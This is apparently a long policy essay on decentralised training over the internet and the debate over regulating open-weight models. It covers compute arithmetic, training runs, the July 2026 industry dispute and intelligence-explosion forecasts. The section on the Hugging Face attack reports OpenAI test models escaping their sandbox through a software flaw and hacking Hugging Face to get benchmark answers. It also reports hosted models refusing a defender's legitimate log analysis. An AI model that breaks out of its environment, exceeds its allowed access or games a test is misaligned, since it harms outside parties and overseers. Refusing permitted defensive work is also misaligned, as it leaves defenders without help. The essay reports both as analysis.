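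Chips in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, a report on a training system from the startup Pluralis. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that a typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, which is more than ten thousand times slower. It then calculates the largest model that machines could synchronise in ten minutes:

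- 60 million bits a second × 600 seconds = 36 billion bits
- 36 billion ÷ 2 = 18 billion bits, since each machine has to send its gradient and receive the average
- 18 billion ÷ 32 bits per number ≈ 560 million numbers

Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million parameters. Kimi K3 is nearly 5,000 times that size.

The machines have to synchronise after every batch, which takes longer for larger models. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each synchronisation would take about eight days. Training it took roughly 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

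Home computers also drop out of training runs. Avraham and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in its own data centre, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Conventional training stops whenever one machine fails, so it would hardly ever be running on a network of strangers' computers.

### Sending updates less often

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works like this:

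1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each machine trains its copy on its own data for up to 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each machine calculates the total difference between the copy it started with and the copy it has now.
4. The machines average these differences, apply the average to the shared model and begin again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the machines send 500 times less data. The quality of the model fell only slightly in the original experiments.

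Some loss is unavoidable, because the copies drift apart while they train separately, and the average of several good changes may not be a good change. The loss grows as more machines join. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase divided it by 1.5 again, the totals would be as follows.

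| Machines with their own copy | Computation needed to match one machine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 64 | 2.3 times |
| 512 | 3.4 times |
| 4,096 | 5.1 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Only the step from one to eight was measured. The rest is a simple extrapolation and could be wrong in either direction. If it is roughly right, a network of 10,000 machines would waste five-sixths of its computing power, which would make training expensive but still possible.

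### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also compress what they send. One way is quantisation, which works on updates just as it does on weights. Another is to send only the largest changes.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that used both. The software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. It used 2 bits for each number's value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took up 64 × 14 = 896 bits. An uncompressed block would have taken up 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

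This method leaves out more than 98% of every update, which would ruin the training without error correction. Each machine therefore keeps a record of what it left out and adds nearly all of it to its next update. If every update would change a weight slightly in the same direction, the unsent changes add up until the total is large enough to send.

The machines exchanged these compressed updates once every 30 steps. Compression and less frequent exchange together reduced the traffic about 4,400-fold. In each round, the machines trained for 20 minutes and synchronised for about 70 seconds. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model a seventh of the size, needed more than eight minutes of synchronising for every 38 minutes of training.

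A later version of DiLoCo sends the model one part at a time while the machines continue to train, so the chips are rarely idle.

### Splitting the model between machines

All these methods require each participant to hold the entire model. Anyone was free to join the training of Covenant-72B, but each participant needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few people could afford. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's report from the startup Macrocosmos, puts the rent for such a server at about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day.

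The alternative is to split the model's layers between machines. The first machine runs the first few layers and passes its results to the second, which runs the next few, and so on. The last machine compares the prediction with the real text, and corrections travel back along the chain. Each machine needs enough memory for only its own layers, so someone with a single gaming graphics card can take part.

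However, the machines have to pass results along constantly. In Pluralis-8B, a model Pluralis trained this way, the results for 4,096 tokens contained 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total. Sending them over a connection of 200 megabits a second takes more than three seconds at every link in the chain.

Pluralis solved this by designing the layers so that their results always follow a limited set of patterns, which every machine has in advance. A machine can then send about 50 numbers for each token instead of 5,120, and the next machine can rebuild the full set exactly. The transfer takes about 0.03 seconds. Several machines hold each group of layers in case one leaves, and every 20 steps they average a random 5% of their weights in the background.

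Splitting by layers also becomes more practical as models grow. If the layers are twice as wide, the machines send twice as much data but do four times as much computation, so they spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

Avraham and colleagues calculate that the network training Pluralis-8B processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster would have. Cruz reports a similar figure, about 65%, for Orion-100B.

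*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* describes a method that gives each block of layers its own training goal to avoid the constant traffic. In a small test, it worked nearly as well as ordinary training. In a simulation of unreliable connections, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

### Sharing out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than any other part of training. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful approaches more likely. Most of the work is producing the attempts, and each machine can do this alone. It downloads the latest weights, generates some attempts and sends back the text. Training still works if the attempts come from a version of the model that is a few updates old.

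Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet in 2025. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and together they did four times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights. The run started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already published. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they couldn't tell whether decentralised training was the cause.

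Contributors must still be able to run the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a project using a model with 8.3 billion parameters, in which each Mac had to download about 9 gigabytes of weights every few minutes. A model the size of Kimi K3 would exclude nearly everyone without a rack of servers.

Even so, improving a published model is probably the most useful thing a decentralised network could do in the next few years, because a company has already paid for the base model and the network only has to add to it.

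### What people have trained so far

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch. Data on Pluralis' smaller runs come from the company's *What is Agora?*, and the rest come from the reports already mentioned. Where a developer did not report the total computation, the table estimates it at six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who took part |
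|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors, with up to 14 servers |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | Volunteers with over 1,700 consumer-grade chips |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200s; at least 70 participants |
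| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone with a suitable card; 330 machines |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | Macrocosmos, with 48 rented chips |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10^21 | Pluralis' community |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of a training run, though developers like to advertise it. Orion-100B is the largest model in the table, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days to save money, and Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much computation. 0G, another startup, has tested its software on a model with 107 billion parameters. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. These tests show that the software can handle large models, but a useful model needs far more training.

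Covenant-72B is the best evidence that decentralised training can produce a competent model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Consilience, which was still being trained, scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. But Llama 2 came out in 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but calls it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

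No decentralised run since then appears to have used more computation. Covenant-72B relied on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in cryptocurrency for contributing computing power. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor after a dispute over its governance, according to Own Your Mind. Later that month, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans to train a far larger model on the part of the network that Covenant-72B had used, without that part's founders.

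dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters that emerged that summer from a 70-day competition among contributors. Each contributor privately trained the best version so far, and the result replaced that version if it was measurably better at predicting text. This happened 203 times. The developers say the model outperforms Covenant-72B on average across 11 tests, but they don't name the training datasets or say whether anyone checked them for the test questions. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, which at that point had only random, untrained weights.

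One donor can still provide more computing power than any of these networks has gathered. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a fully open model trained on chips donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was due to finish training on 18 trillion tokens on 1 December. The full run would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the total for Covenant-72B.

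### Whether decentralised networks can catch up

In December 2025, after reviewing more than 100 papers, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training at frontier scale was technically feasible, but that the networks were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

The case for feasibility is an extrapolation from INTELLECT-1, which used only two of the methods above, DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Switching to 4-bit updates and sending a quarter of the numbers would reduce traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers normally train larger models on proportionally more text, so the computation would rise 64-fold. Sending updates while training continues could allow the model to double in size again, which would quadruple the computation. Together, these changes could increase the computation in a run like INTELLECT-1 about 256-fold,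 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without faster connections. Nobody has tested all these methods together at that scale.

Finding enough chips is harder. The largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth as much computation as a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four every year.

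| Years after December 2025 | Growth of decentralised runs | Growth of frontier runs | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 20 times | 5 times | 250 times |
| 2 | 400 times | 25 times | 63 times |
| 3 | 8,000 times | 125 times | 16 times |
| 4 | 160,000 times | 625 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 3.2 million times | 3,125 times | None |

On these figures, decentralised runs would catch up at the end of 2030. Epoch AI puts the catch-up time at five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000-fold.

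The calculation assumes that 20-fold growth can continue, so Epoch AI looked for earlier projects that might show its limits. Folding@home, a network of volunteers whose computers simulate how proteins move, did 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. Running at that rate for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is very different work, so the total gives only a rough idea of how much computing people might pool. A startup's language model might also attract fewer volunteers than Folding@home, which was helping medical research.

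Bitcoin suggests a higher limit, because the people who run its machines are paid. Epoch AI values those machines at about $30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, so a training network would have to attract that much investment from scratch. Its rewards would also have to compete with what owners could earn by renting out their chips.

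From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold in computation, which could sustain the current pace for three to six years. At its own growth rate of 20-fold a year, however, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase only 2.8 years. After 2.8 years, the frontier would have grown nearly 100-fold, and the largest decentralised run would still be about 19 times smaller. Epoch AI therefore has stronger grounds than its article suggests for doubting that decentralised training will catch up this decade.

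Growth also appears slower in 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of the roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP that a twentyfold increase over Consilience would have required. One year is too short to establish a trend, especially when a single large run could change the result. Pluralis increased its computation about 19-fold between Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B, but its next run was smaller.

The companies with the most chips have little reason to join such a network, because they can build data centres that train more efficiently. Even Prime Intellect used conventional centralised training for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2. The companies with the most chips do use distributed training methods themselves, however. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a new form of DiLoCo trained a model over slow connections more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation, and that it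 can combine older and newer chips in one run.

Most controls still work when a big company trains a model across several sites. Epoch AI imagines a firm splitting a 10-gigawatt training run among ten one-gigawatt sites. Each site would use as much electricity as about 800,000 households, and the same company would be responsible for all ten.

### What this means for regulation

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training limits how small a model governments can control through large data centres, but not that AI is impossible to regulate. If a network can train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, inspecting data centres won't stop people from having models trained with that much compute.

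That limit is low today. Training Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and a two-hundredth of California's. A network running at the average speed of Pluralis-8B's 40-day training run would need about 36 years to reach the EU's threshold.

But models trained below the limit will become more capable as algorithms improve. If the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, in three years a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will need less than Covenant-72B used. Decentralised networks could then reproduce today's larger models without growing, though they wouldn't be the first to train them.

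Decentralised training hardly matters while Moonshot and Z.ai publish better models for free, because anyone who wants a capable model can download one. Kryś and colleagues point out that it would matter more if those companies stopped publishing. A government that closed the main source of open models would give people a much stronger reason to pool their chips.

### Who can be held responsible for a network

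For now, each of these networks depends on organisations that a court could identify. Pluralis decided who could take part in Pluralis-8B, although it calls its runs "permissionless". An admission service checked each machine's memory, connection and software, and gave those it admitted a pass that expired unless renewed. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in, and the run accepted only about 60 contributors at a time. Pluralis also ran every machine that held the model's first and last layers. If a court had ordered the company to stop, nobody else could have continued the run without replacing those machines.

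The contributors were less like hobbyists than the phrase "consumer GPUs" suggests. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than a home computer has, and more than a fifth of the machines used a data-centre GPU. Pluralis says some contributors rent machines from major cloud providers, which could check their customers' identities and keep records, as they might for any other large user of chips.

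Covenant-72B came closer to working without an organiser. A program called a validator tested whether each contributor's update improved the model, then chose up to 20 updates for each round. But somebody still had to run the validator, and the participants exchanged their updates through storage they rented from Cloudflare. At most about 20 servers contributed at once, so Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run in the world, used roughly 160 B200s at a time. That is about half of what the November rule lets one overseas data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

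Governments can also target the network's payments. Somebody who spends $1,200 a day on a server needs to turn the network's cryptocurrency into dollars, usually through a regulated exchange. The sanctions on Tornado Cash reduced its use even though its code kept running. A training network would probably be more fragile than Tornado Cash, because it needs expensive machines to keep working for weeks.

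But removing an organiser doesn't always end a network. Bittensor carried on after Covenant AI left, and within months other people had used it to train Teutonic-I in a competition. A law based on compute thresholds would be hard to apply to that competition, because each contributor trained separately and chose their own data, so there was no single run to measure and no obvious developer to notify a regulator. The simplest solution would be to make whoever runs the competition responsible for the combined result.

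Individual contributors are harder to regulate. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) lists most of its contributors by online nickname. Governments could register chips so that officials know who owns large numbers of accelerators. This would work reasonably well for a network like Covenant-72B, because each participant needed a full server, which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would already require owners to register. It would work badly for a network of gaming cards, because officials would have to register millions of people who use their cards only for games.

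Kryś and colleagues suggest combining identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of how customers use chips, and controls inside the chips. They found in 2025 that work on these measures was too slow. They particularly worry that low-communication methods could prevent any one cloud firm from seeing the full size of a run, so firms might need to share information. They also think export controls remain useful and could become more precise by covering chips' memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within a server.

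Detection may be easier than it seems. A network that wants strangers to contribute has to advertise, and officials can read the announcements too. Pluralis, for example, published a live dashboard showing its run's progress and the locations of the machines. Governments would probably know about a large public run from its first day, but they would have trouble stopping it if nobody was in charge.

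That problem becomes more serious if the finished model also stays inside the network. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without any participant ever holding all the weights. Such a model wouldn't be open-weight, because people could use it only through the network, and this would remove the difficulty of recalling copies. But if the machines also coordinated themselves, no company could withdraw the model or block a dangerous user. Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and report that developers of decentralised AI recognise it but have no clear solution.

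## What restricting open models would cost

Rules on releases, chips and cloud firms could slow open-weight AI, but they would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. When many critics say open AI "can't be governed", they partly mean that this burden would be too great. In July 2026, much of the American technology industry publicly argued about it.

### The July 2026 dispute

The argument started within a week of Kimi K3's announcement, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale to build it, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. In a law-and-economics blog article, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) points out that the alleged misconduct involved fraudulent access to a closed model and smuggled chips. Moonshot could have done both without publishing any weights.

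On 24 July companies released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government to avoid premature restrictions. The copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270 signatories. They accept that people can modify a published model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, and OpenAI and Google joined that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

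Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American developers from competition without stopping criminals. He wants the government to keep powerful chips out of China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

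Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computers on which customers run open models |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Hosts open models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed late | Sell access to closed models, but also publish some open ones |
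| Anthropic | Declined to sign | Sells only closed models and accuses Chinese rivals of copying them |

The late signatures are weak evidence of what OpenAI and Google believe. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models only days earlier, and signing didn't commit either company to publish anything.

### Where users would go

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative moves their use to places where nobody supervises it. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

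Neither example involves open models, so they show that people evade rules on useful technology, but not how many would do so here. A ban also can't make people who run downloaded models at home harder to monitor, because nobody was monitoring them anyway. The argument is stronger for a startup that uses a Chinese model through Amazon or Google and might switch to a less careful host abroad. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, warned of this in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. He expected the government to discourage regulated companies from using Chinese models, but advised it not to scare the big cloud firms away from hosting them, because startups would then go to "sketchier providers".

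The shutdown of Fable 5 in June offers some direct evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the shutdown as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. It also reports that Z.ai's shares rose 33%. Investors evidently expected customers to switch, though the share price doesn't show how many did.

Many American firms had already moved to Chinese open-weight models without any ban. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* puts these models at more than 60% of the tokens that US firms used through OpenRouter in one month of 2026, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. Foundation Capital invests in startups, and OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models, so the share across the whole economy is probably much lower.

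The effects would depend on whose models a government restricted. If the US limited only American releases, users could switch to Chinese models such as Kimi, and criminals would have roughly the same tools as before. If it banned Chinese models, American firms would switch to American ones, while the rest of the world kept using Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares such a ban to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices and reduced choice and innovation in the US, while Chinese carmakers expanded rapidly abroad.

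All of this assumes that China keeps publishing open models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, reports that President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI the same week Moonshot announced Kimi K3. But Uren doubted that Beijing would stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. China's draft export rules of October 2026 suggest that it wants at least the option of restricting them.

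If China stopped releasing its best models, users would be left with open models that, by Raschka's measure, start about six months behind the closed frontier instead of two. If American developers stopped too, the best open model would fall further behind until a developer in a third country, such as France's Mistral, published a better one.

Coordination between the two governments would make restrictions more effective, but also more harmful to ordinary users. A hospital loses little from a ban if it can switch to an equally good foreign model, but may lose a lot if it has no alternative. Critics can therefore claim that a ban would be both useless and ruinous only if they mean different users, for example that it would fail to stop a criminal gang but ruin a hospital.

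Gomes would rather keep models open and build controls into chips. The chips would record large training runs and regularly report their compliance to an authority. Another rule would tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission. That would effectively end open release of those models, so Gomes is closer to the supporters of restriction than the paper's title suggests. The controls would also take years to reach enough chips.

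### The attack on Hugging Face

The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Their best example happened that same month.

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had weakened the models' refusals to see the most they could do. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The test computers had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server running a program called Artifactory.

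The models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset caused one of its machines to run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected passwords and access keys and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Forlini reports that most of the attacker's roughly 17,600 actions failed, and it issued every destructive command to the cloud system with a setting that only simulates the result.

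Hugging Face's AI monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the attacker had done, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Brookings quotes Hugging Face's later explanation that "their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one."

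The team then used GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to reconstruct the attack, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the log nor the working credentials in it had to leave the company's systems.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that its own models were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI realised this on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

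### What the attack shows about defence

The attack shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a defender during an emergency, and that an open model can help instead. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open source was the fastest way to give every defender the capabilities that attackers have.

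But a closed model with fewer restrictions might have worked just as well. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models, and other companies could apply before anyone attacks them. They would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside firm, and the programme wouldn't help a small company that hadn't applied in time. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), says closed models also regularly refuse authorised security testing, even when the tester has written permission. It recommends different levels of access, with users accountable for what they do.

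GLM-5.2 was also much weaker at hacking than the best closed models, getting less than half as far through AISI's simulated attack. Reading an attacker's log evidently takes less skill than carrying out the attack. A rule that withheld only models capable of such an attack might therefore not have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2.

The attack is equally poor evidence that closed models are safe. OpenAI had kept the weights private, and its models still broke into another company. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. But it could then switch off the research prototype and block access to it, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

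Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the field. A software company can fix a flaw and send customers the update. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He thinks tests should settle such questions before a model is released. The Hugging Face case can't settle them, because it concerns a single cyberattack, and the argument for open defence is strongest in software.

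Stout's argument for open defence relies on less powerful models. The owners of billions of devices could use help detecting fraudulent emails or checking logs, and not all of them will pay $200 a month for a frontier subscription. Small local models could do much of this work, and few proposals would restrict them.

Lambert warns that if governments restrict open models heavily, people may think the danger has passed and stop preparing, even though other developers will eventually reach the same capabilities. Nobody can quantify this risk, but it is a reason to fund defences alongside any restriction.

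### Concentration of power and national dependence

Closed models leave decisions about a widely used technology to the few companies that run them. Brookings warns that if a handful of such companies dominate American AI, they could also shape the rules to keep out competitors. The letter's signatories add that each provider becomes a single point of failure, so one breach or fault can affect many customers.

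Open models make countries without their own large data centres less dependent on foreign services. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where firms rent computing power. Only 30 have regions with AI chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A ministry elsewhere can download a small model, adapt it to local languages and run it on ordinary servers without sending citizens' records abroad.

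But the ministry would still depend on whoever trained the model. Gomes acknowledges that running someone else's model cheaply doesn't enable a country to train its own. The ministry would have to accept the developer's choice of training data and wait for Moonshot or Amazon to publish anything better. Larger models also need foreign chips, which the United States may refuse to sell.

This is a milder form of dependence than renting a closed model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, every customer lost it within hours, including those in countries that had no part in the dispute. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, people who had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it. They would fall behind gradually and have time to look for a replacement.

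Restricting future releases would remove part of this protection. Countries could keep their old copies, but they would need a foreign service for anything more capable. A government that wanted to spare other countries this loss could offer them guaranteed access to closed models, though after June 2026 they might not trust an American guarantee.

### Investment in better models

Ball thinks open models have a drawback too. In his post of 17 July, he called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that he later distinguished the spread of AI from the improvement of the best models. He thinks open and closed models speed up the spread about equally, but he argues that open models hold back improvement because investors won't spend billions on a lead that free competitors quickly erase.

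In an earlier essay that Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argued that laboratories have only a few months after a release to recover their costs before competition reduces their margins. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month, after running costs, until an open model matches it, and $0.3 billion a month afterwards. With a four-month lead, it earns $8.4 billion in its first year, less than its development cost. With an eight-month lead, it earns $13.2 billion, so a longer lead could determine whether the laboratory recovers its investment that year.

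Stout replies that Ball can't claim both that being at the frontier is very valuable and that open models will destroy the incentive to reach it. This doesn't quite answer Ball, since a lead can be very valuable and still be too short to recover what it cost. Stout's comparison with Linux is more persuasive. Linux is free, yet companies pay people to improve it because they profit from products built on it. Nvidia has a similar reason to support open models, which increase demand for its chips. But a frontier model costs far more than most software projects, and nobody has shown that companies would keep paying to develop free ones in order to profit from other products.

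Investment has so far continued despite competition from open models, and customers kept paying for closed models in 2026 even though the best open ones were only months behind. Ball could still be right that investment would have been higher without open models.

Lambert accepts that open models reduce laboratories' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, but considers this good for society. In Lambert's view, it gives people more time to solve the problems new abilities create and makes power less concentrated. Neither Lambert nor Ball is neutral, since Lambert's Interconnects AI signed the letter and Ball's employer sells closed models. They largely agree about the economic effect and mostly disagree about whether faster progress at the frontier is desirable.

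Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Ball also predicted a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism", with governments providing AI as a public service. Stout answers that private companies already supply free public goods such as open-source software. Ball's prediction is much weaker than his argument about investment, and he didn't propose a ban based on either.

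### Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), published on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick rejects the idea that Anthropic's position is a compromise. The headline continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, also says Anthropic's proposals amount to a ban. Masnick argues that restrictions would leave the world building its software on non-American models, and he finds Anthropic's complaints about distillation hypocritical because the company had itself collected pirated books.

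Chip controls and defences against distillation make it harder for Chinese companies to build good models, whether open or closed, but they don't forbid anyone to publish one. Under mandatory testing, however, a developer whose model failed might have to keep it closed.

Applying the same test to everyone could still be much harder on open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends judging a closed model with its safeguards and monitoring in place, but an open one by what a well-resourced user could make it do after fine-tuning. Suppose a closed model and an open model could give equally dangerous help with a biological weapon if neither had safeguards. The closed model might pass because its developer blocks such requests, while the open one would fail. This reflects a real difference in risk, but open developers would hit the limit first.

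If the limit were so low that even closed frontier models passed only because of their safeguards, no equally capable open model could pass. Masnick would then be right about frontier models. Weaker models could still pass, and Amodei would exempt those built by startups and universities. He hasn't specified a limit. He says tests should show whether developers can make capable open models safe enough, and points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts.

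Testing would also cost money, which Mishcon de Reya thinks a rich laboratory could spare more easily than a small open-source team. A $2 million evaluation would hardly matter to Anthropic, for example, but it would cost more than twice as much as an $800,000 training run. The firm favours a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers, provided that AI laboratories don't set the threshold alone.

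A narrow rule would preserve most of what people value in open models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would withhold only the most capable tier and leave the rest open for private use, work in neglected languages, reproducible research and independent audits. Many of these uses need a good model rather than the best one. The rule would do more harm if closed models pulled far ahead, because, as Lambert warns, customising an open model may then be of little use.

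Lambert opposes heavy restrictions but wants the best models to be available under controlled access several months before open models match them. A law could require that gap by delaying the release of any open model that crossed a danger threshold. Users of open models already wait a few months for comparable models, so requiring that delay by law would do them little harm. A delay of several years would harm them far more and give them a strong reason to look for models from countries without the rule.

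## Whether transformative AI could come from open work

The last premise of the case against regulation is that open developers can build the systems that people fear most. If they never could, regulators' weak control over them would matter much less.

Transformative AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. No benchmark measures this, so people often discuss a more specific event, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which then do the research even faster. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years. They say this could compress years of progress into months, though they call the evidence preliminary. Their co-authors include researchers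 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open work might produce transformative AI before any closed laboratory does, or soon after one. If open work came first, rules for closed laboratories would not cover it at all. If it came second, much would depend on how people used the time in between.

### A company that publishes its best models

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best closed models when it came out, close enough to make overtaking them imaginable. But that gap only counts models its rivals had already released, and those rivals keep better ones in-house.

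To take the lead, an open developer would need as much computing power as the richest closed laboratories have, and someone to pay for it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because investors doubt the economics of giving weights away. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin also proposes that closed laboratories sell open ones the right to train on the closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. The money might help an open developer take the lead, but distillation would only help it follow closely, because it would be learning from a stronger model that already exists.

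The developer would also need a reason to publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), lists several that apply to companies. A firm may sell something that becomes more valuable when others can use the idea freely, as Nvidia does, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish their work. He adds that even a short period of exclusive knowledge can be very profitable.

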